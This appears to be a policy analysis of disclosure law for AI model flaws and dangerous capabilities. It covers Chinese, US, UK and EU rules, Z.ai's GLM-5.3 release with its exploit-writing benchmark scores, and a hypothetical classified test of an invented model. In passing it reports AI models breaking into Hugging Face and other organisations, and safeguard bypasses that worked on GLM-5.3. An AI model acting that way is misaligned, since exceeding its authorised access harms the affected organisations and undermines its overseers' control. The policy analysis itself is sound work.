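Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker can keep a report of a flaw private until the fix is ready. China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 1, 2021, require a product's maker to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. They encourage independent finders to report to the ministry too, but do not require it.

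The rules also limit what finders may publish or share. Finders may not release details before a fix is available unless the maker and the authorities agree, and they may not distribute tools designed to exploit the flaw. They may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in Windows could tell Microsoft but not CERT/CC. If a flaw affected products from 20 companies, the researcher would have to contact all 20 directly.

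An early case showed the pressure on people who find flaws. In November 2021 an Alibaba engineer privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, to the American foundation that maintains it. International custom treats this as good practice. The following month China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw.

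The main fear abroad is that Chinese intelligence agencies use the flaw reports to attack foreign networks before the makers can release patches. The Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traced how the industry ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including a part of the Ministry of State Security linked to hacking operations. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese state-backed groups had used more previously unknown flaws in the first full year of the rules, and described the rules as a likely reason.

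This evidence shows that the agencies have an opportunity and that the timing fits, but not that a particular report led to a particular attack. The groups might have become better at finding flaws themselves, or Microsoft at noticing attacks. Microsoft has nevertheless acted on the suspicion. After hackers broke into its SharePoint software in July 2025, it stopped giving sample exploit code in advance to security partners in countries that make them report flaws to the government, including China.

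It isn't clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product", the rules' term for hardware and software. If it did, Chinese researchers could rarely publish one without permission, because few jailbreaks have a complete fix. Yet they publish many. Researchers at Peking University released the question that made R1 reason without end, and Fangcun and Concordia published unflattering results about DeepSeek's models. Chinese authorities do not seem to apply the rules strictly to the behaviour of models. They could start to, and Plum's developer would then have to tell the ministry about the Seoul jailbreak while Alder was still vulnerable.

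### Flaws that Western governments keep

American and British agencies also keep some flaws for their own use. The United States decides which flaws to keep through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. When an agency discovers a flaw that isn't publicly known, representatives of several departments weigh its value for spying, police work or military operations against the danger to people who use the product. The NSA provides the secretariat. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it has not said how many it kept.

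Britain's equivalent, which the intelligence agency GCHQ described publicly in 2018, starts from the assumption that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and hard cases go to a board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, so one organisation both defends British networks and benefits from flaws in foreign ones. Flaws that an ally has already reviewed and passed to Britain can skip the process. The American charter also allows for agreements with foreign partners, which puts originator control, the supplying country's right to decide who else is told, ahead of warning the maker.

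Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used one in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread, disrupting hospitals across England. Western governments later attributed the worm to North Korean hackers.

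The NSA helped form the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign computers, so someone who finds a flaw might have a milder version of the worry that people have about the Chinese ministry. But reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, and a company can send its report to the maker instead.

Neither country's process suits jailbreaks. The American charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features, and most jailbreaks could fit that description. An agency that found a reliable jailbreak in a Chinese model used by foreign officials might want to keep it secret, and it is unclear whether anyone would have to review that decision.

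### Two weeks' notice for GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai tried a form of advance notice for a capability instead of a defect. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before.

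Z.ai's account of how the capability arose is slightly inconsistent. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says it developed faster than expected late in training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise. Both can be true if the company wanted the capability to improve and it improved more than planned.

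Z.ai published detailed capability scores for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve finding known flaws, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 attack-writing tasks, it completed 105 with a two-hour limit and 130 with a six-hour limit, while GLM-5.2 completed 29 and 39. An Anthropic model completed 181 and 247. Reuters identifies that model as Mythos 5, but the card attributes the same figures to Fable 5. GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the best American products at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks.

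The company had also tried the model on real software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the company's partners as Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They verified 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some in Windows, Android and macOS. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium to high risk, while Axios calls them critical and high, a considerable difference for anyone deciding what to patch first.

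All the listed partners are Chinese. Under the 2021 rules, they could report an unpublished flaw to Microsoft or Apple but not to Gold Eagle or CERT/CC. Z.ai opened a public disclosure site on the day of the announcement, but it is not known how many of the flaws had also gone to Chinese ministries by then.

Much less is public about the safety review. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, vetted security partners took part in two weeks of evaluation. The model card reports no refusal rates, no results from attempts to bypass the safeguards and no comparison of the model before and after the review, so outsiders cannot tell what Z.ai changed while it waited.

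Even the length of the delay is uncertain. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release of the weights to August 25, three days ahead of schedule, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates it to August 28. A delay of 11 to 14 days gives defenders little time compared with the 90 days Project Zero allows for a single flaw.

Z.ai told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. A "trusted access" programme was meant to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but once anyone could download the model, it could restrict use only on Z.ai's own service. The company acknowledged this limit, which critics cited by Reuters also pointed out.

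The strongest criticism came a month later from a competitor, Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Simple bypass techniques worked in their tests, which supports this claim. CAISI and Japan's institute also found that the model could write exploits roughly as well as Z.ai had announced, so the delay had not removed that ability. Fasano and colleagues accepted that the model could also benefit defenders.

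Z.ai had made that case from the start, arguing that small security teams and volunteers need tools as good as those Anthropic gives its chosen partners. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. An incident in July supports its argument. Axios reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because leading American models refused to help under their safeguards.

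The public had little evidence of serious harm in the first five or six weeks. On October 6 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But that is a short period, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with Z.ai that an investigator could check.

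The delay would have given defenders more useful notice if Z.ai had let foreign institutes test the model during those two weeks. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights came out. Anthropic and UK AISI had given defenders a longer warning. Their April publications about Mythos Preview described the same kind of ability more than four months before anyone could download a model that had it.

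## Which laws demand disclosure, and which forbid it?

Z.ai chose how much notice to give before it released GLM-5.3, but developers have less choice about other disclosures. Laws in Europe, the United States and China require them to reveal some findings about their models and forbid them to reveal others, depending largely on who receives the information. The EU mainly requires private reports to a regulator, while California requires some of the information to be made public. Classification and export laws limit what may go abroad.

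### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Its strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the Act's code of practice on safety say they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

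The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so open weights alone would not excuse a company like Z.ai. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

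Companies can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A signatory writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must describe any process through which governments influence decisions to develop or release a model. That would presumably include the American review under EO 14409. Before releasing a model, the company also submits a report on the model's risks, safeguards and any outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

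*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But a dangerous capability alone does not count as an incident. A company that discovers its model can break into hospital networks has to reassess the risk and update its paperwork, but it has nothing to report as an incident until one occurs.

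The public sees little of this material. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, national security interests and information classified under EU or national law. Officials can still issue warnings, and can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements. UK AISI and CAISI have no power to compel companies, so it is doubtful whether either counts as a regulator. Article 78 restricts what officials do with information they have received, but does not entitle a company to withhold it from them.

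### The Commission's power to test

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, the Commission can demand that a company provide the weights, the source code, access to the servers that host the model, and every level of access its own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did, so that neither the developer nor its home government could learn from the logs which abilities the EU was worried about.

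In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 people there work on AI safety. The code's drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone.

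### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first inquiry concerns the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

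Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on October 14 that its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. She had said earlier that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

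On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report and the Commission's response that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds an infringement, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

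The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research. The text in ETO AGORA excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Another paragraph excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

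Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better, because the Act's exception for real-world testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape. But the official can rely on other parts of the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from the development of their models, as well as from their sale and use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can also count as being on the market when its provider builds it into its own working system. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

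*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may therefore cover models that nobody outside the company can use. This matters here because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Whether the Act covers that model may depend on what else OpenAI used it for. The Commission could more easily say the model was in service if it helped staff write software every day than if it had only ever run in tests. Timing could also help the companies, because although the duties have applied since August 2025, the break-in at Hugging Face came before the Commission could impose fines.

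If the companies win, European officials will have trouble making them disclose what happens in internal tests before a model's release. Outsiders know least about a model in that period, and the developer's home government may be the only other body with access to it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must periodically send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally,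 and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In most cases, an incident qualifies only if someone died or was injured, or if a catastrophic risk caused harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

SB 53 lets a company redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. The company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency, which could include an agreement on classified testing.

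New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed after its passage brought it close to California's SB 53, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A company can meet most of California's and the EU's requirements with the same paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53.

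President Trump tried to limit such laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. It could not suspend either state's law by itself.

### Export law and published research

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, even in conversation, counts as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". For example, an American developer that lets a French engineer in California read its controlled source code has exported the code to France. Many of these releases need no licence, but some do, depending on the technology and the country.

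These regulations generally do not cover published information. Unclassified technology counts as published once anyone can obtain it, for instance from a journal or a public website, and share it freely. The regulations also exclude technology produced by fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. A foreign doctoral student at an American university can therefore help study a model's jailbreaks without a licence. The project can lose this exemption if the university lets a government sponsor veto the paper for security reasons.

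The exclusions partly reflect the American constitution, since requiring a licence to publish would restrain speech in advance. They also follow a policy President Reagan set in 1985, under which fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and the government should classify any research that national security requires it to control.

Most findings about models would raise few problems under export law, even before publication. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and a score of 22 out of 40 does not help anyone build one. A working method for writing exploits is more likely to be covered, because the regulations control technology for developing intrusion software, but they exempt reporting a flaw to the people who will fix it.

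### Secrecy and exports in China

Chinese developers face more uncertainty about what they may say. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers matters that affect national security and interests, including those in science and technology. Officials decide what is secret, at which level and for how long. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law also protects documents and data related to national security, even if they are not state secrets. A company that finds its model can attack power grids may have to ask an official whether it can tell anyone abroad.

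Chinese law requires a company to pass a security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, although since March 2024 a company need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified it or made an announcement. Article 36 of the Data Security Law is harder to satisfy, because it forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. Lawyers could argue about whether the EU's AI Office is such a body, but a company facing penalties in China would be unlikely to hand over data on the assumption that it isn't.

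The commerce ministry's draft export list, published on October 16, 2026, proposes controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, so Shanghai AI Laboratory's published reports and the weights of GLM-5.3 would remain free to circulate.

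The exemption protects only what is already public, not technology being first published. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which implies that some new releases would need a licence. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. In the United States, by contrast, publishing unclassified technology generally removes it from export control.

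### One classified result

Suppose the NSA tests Larch, the invented American model, on its classified benchmarks and finds that the model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The agency tells three of the developer's employees who hold security clearances. Larch is closed-weight and already on sale in Europe and California, and its developer has signed the EU code.

The three employees must withhold the score and the tasks, and also the fact that the test took place if that is classified. They cannot tell colleagues without clearances, probably including those who write the company's reports to Brussels. Those colleagues may in good faith keep describing Larch as a modest risk.

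The developer has little to report in California, because nobody has been hurt. It can leave the NSA's result out of its next public document, noting the omission as far as secrecy allows, but it cannot claim that Larch has no serious cyber capability. If it made that claim in an earlier document, the three employees have a problem, because a claim that was honest in February becomes misleading when the company leaves it on its website after the briefing.

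The company has no incident to report in Europe either. But the briefing gives it reason to think its risk assessment is out of date, which is grounds for a new one under the code. The code also allows redactions that national security law requires, so an updated report on Larch could omit the NSA's result.

A formal request from the AI Office would be much harder to handle. If the office asked for every evaluation of Larch's hacking ability, including those by governments, a full answer would break American law, but an incomplete or misleading one can bring a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Act has no general exception for information that a foreign government has classified. The developer could reply that American law prevents it from answering fully, but if the test's existence is secret, even that reply would hint that the test took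 place.

In May the developer runs its own test, using staff who know nothing of the briefing. They build a simulated power grid, and Larch breaks into it in 12 of 30 attempts. The US government neither owns nor controls this result, so ordinary classification does not automatically cover it. The developer can publish the result, and in Europe it must add the result to Larch's documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The developer still cannot reveal that the NSA had found the same thing.

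As with UK AISI's own test of Larch, the developer is free to disclose its results only if its test was independent, because American rules treat a document that restates or paraphrases classified information as classified. The agreement with the NSA might also require the company to submit its results for review before publishing them. If the subject were nuclear weapons, even an independent test would not free the developer to disclose its results, because Restricted Data is secret whoever produces it.

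The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so a developer cannot lawfully avoid disclosure by running no tests. A company that never seriously tested a frontier model's hacking ability would be at fault even if the NSA had found nothing.

### Which conflicts are real?

| Situation | Can a company obey both laws? | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office requests all evaluations, and one is classified in the United States | No | Washington permits disclosure, or the AI Office narrows its request |
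| The AI Office demands the weights, and the US Commerce Department requires a licence to send them | No, until Commerce grants the licence | A licence, or tests that do not need the weights |
| The AI Office requests data stored in China | Perhaps not, until Beijing approves | Chinese approval |
| California wants a public risk summary, and federal law forbids some of the detail | Yes | Redaction |
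| An incident must be reported within 5 days in the EU, 72 hours in New York (from 2027) and 15 days in California | Yes | Meet the shortest deadline |

The conflict over weights could arise quickly if Commerce again imposed a licence requirement like the one it placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Even without such a requirement, a European expert's citizenship of a third country could raise a licensing question, because American rules also cover some releases of technology between foreigners abroad.

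No single court or agency can settle these conflicts. Only the US government can declassify the NSA's result. A cleared employee who believes officials classified it wrongly can challenge the decision inside the government and appeal to an interagency panel, but cannot publish the result while waiting. In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 for a missing or misleading report, so competitors and customers cannot sue the developer under the act to get the result.

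The developer could challenge a European fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it, but they might not accept American secrecy as an excuse. American judges have not always deferred to foreign secrecy laws either. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that a French law against disclosing documents did not automatically excuse French companies from producing them in an American lawsuit, and told judges to weigh the interests of both countries.

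Governments can settle a conflict more directly. The United States could send the NSA's result to the EU under their 2007 agreement on classified information, or approve a sentence with the classified details removed for the developer to pass on. The AI Office could also use Article 92 to test Larch itself. It would need a realistic power grid to attack and people who know how to run the test, but nobody would have to hand over an American secret. If the US Commerce Department blocked the transfer of Larch's weights, the office could still test the service that European customers use, with its filters on, and publish a warning based on its own result.
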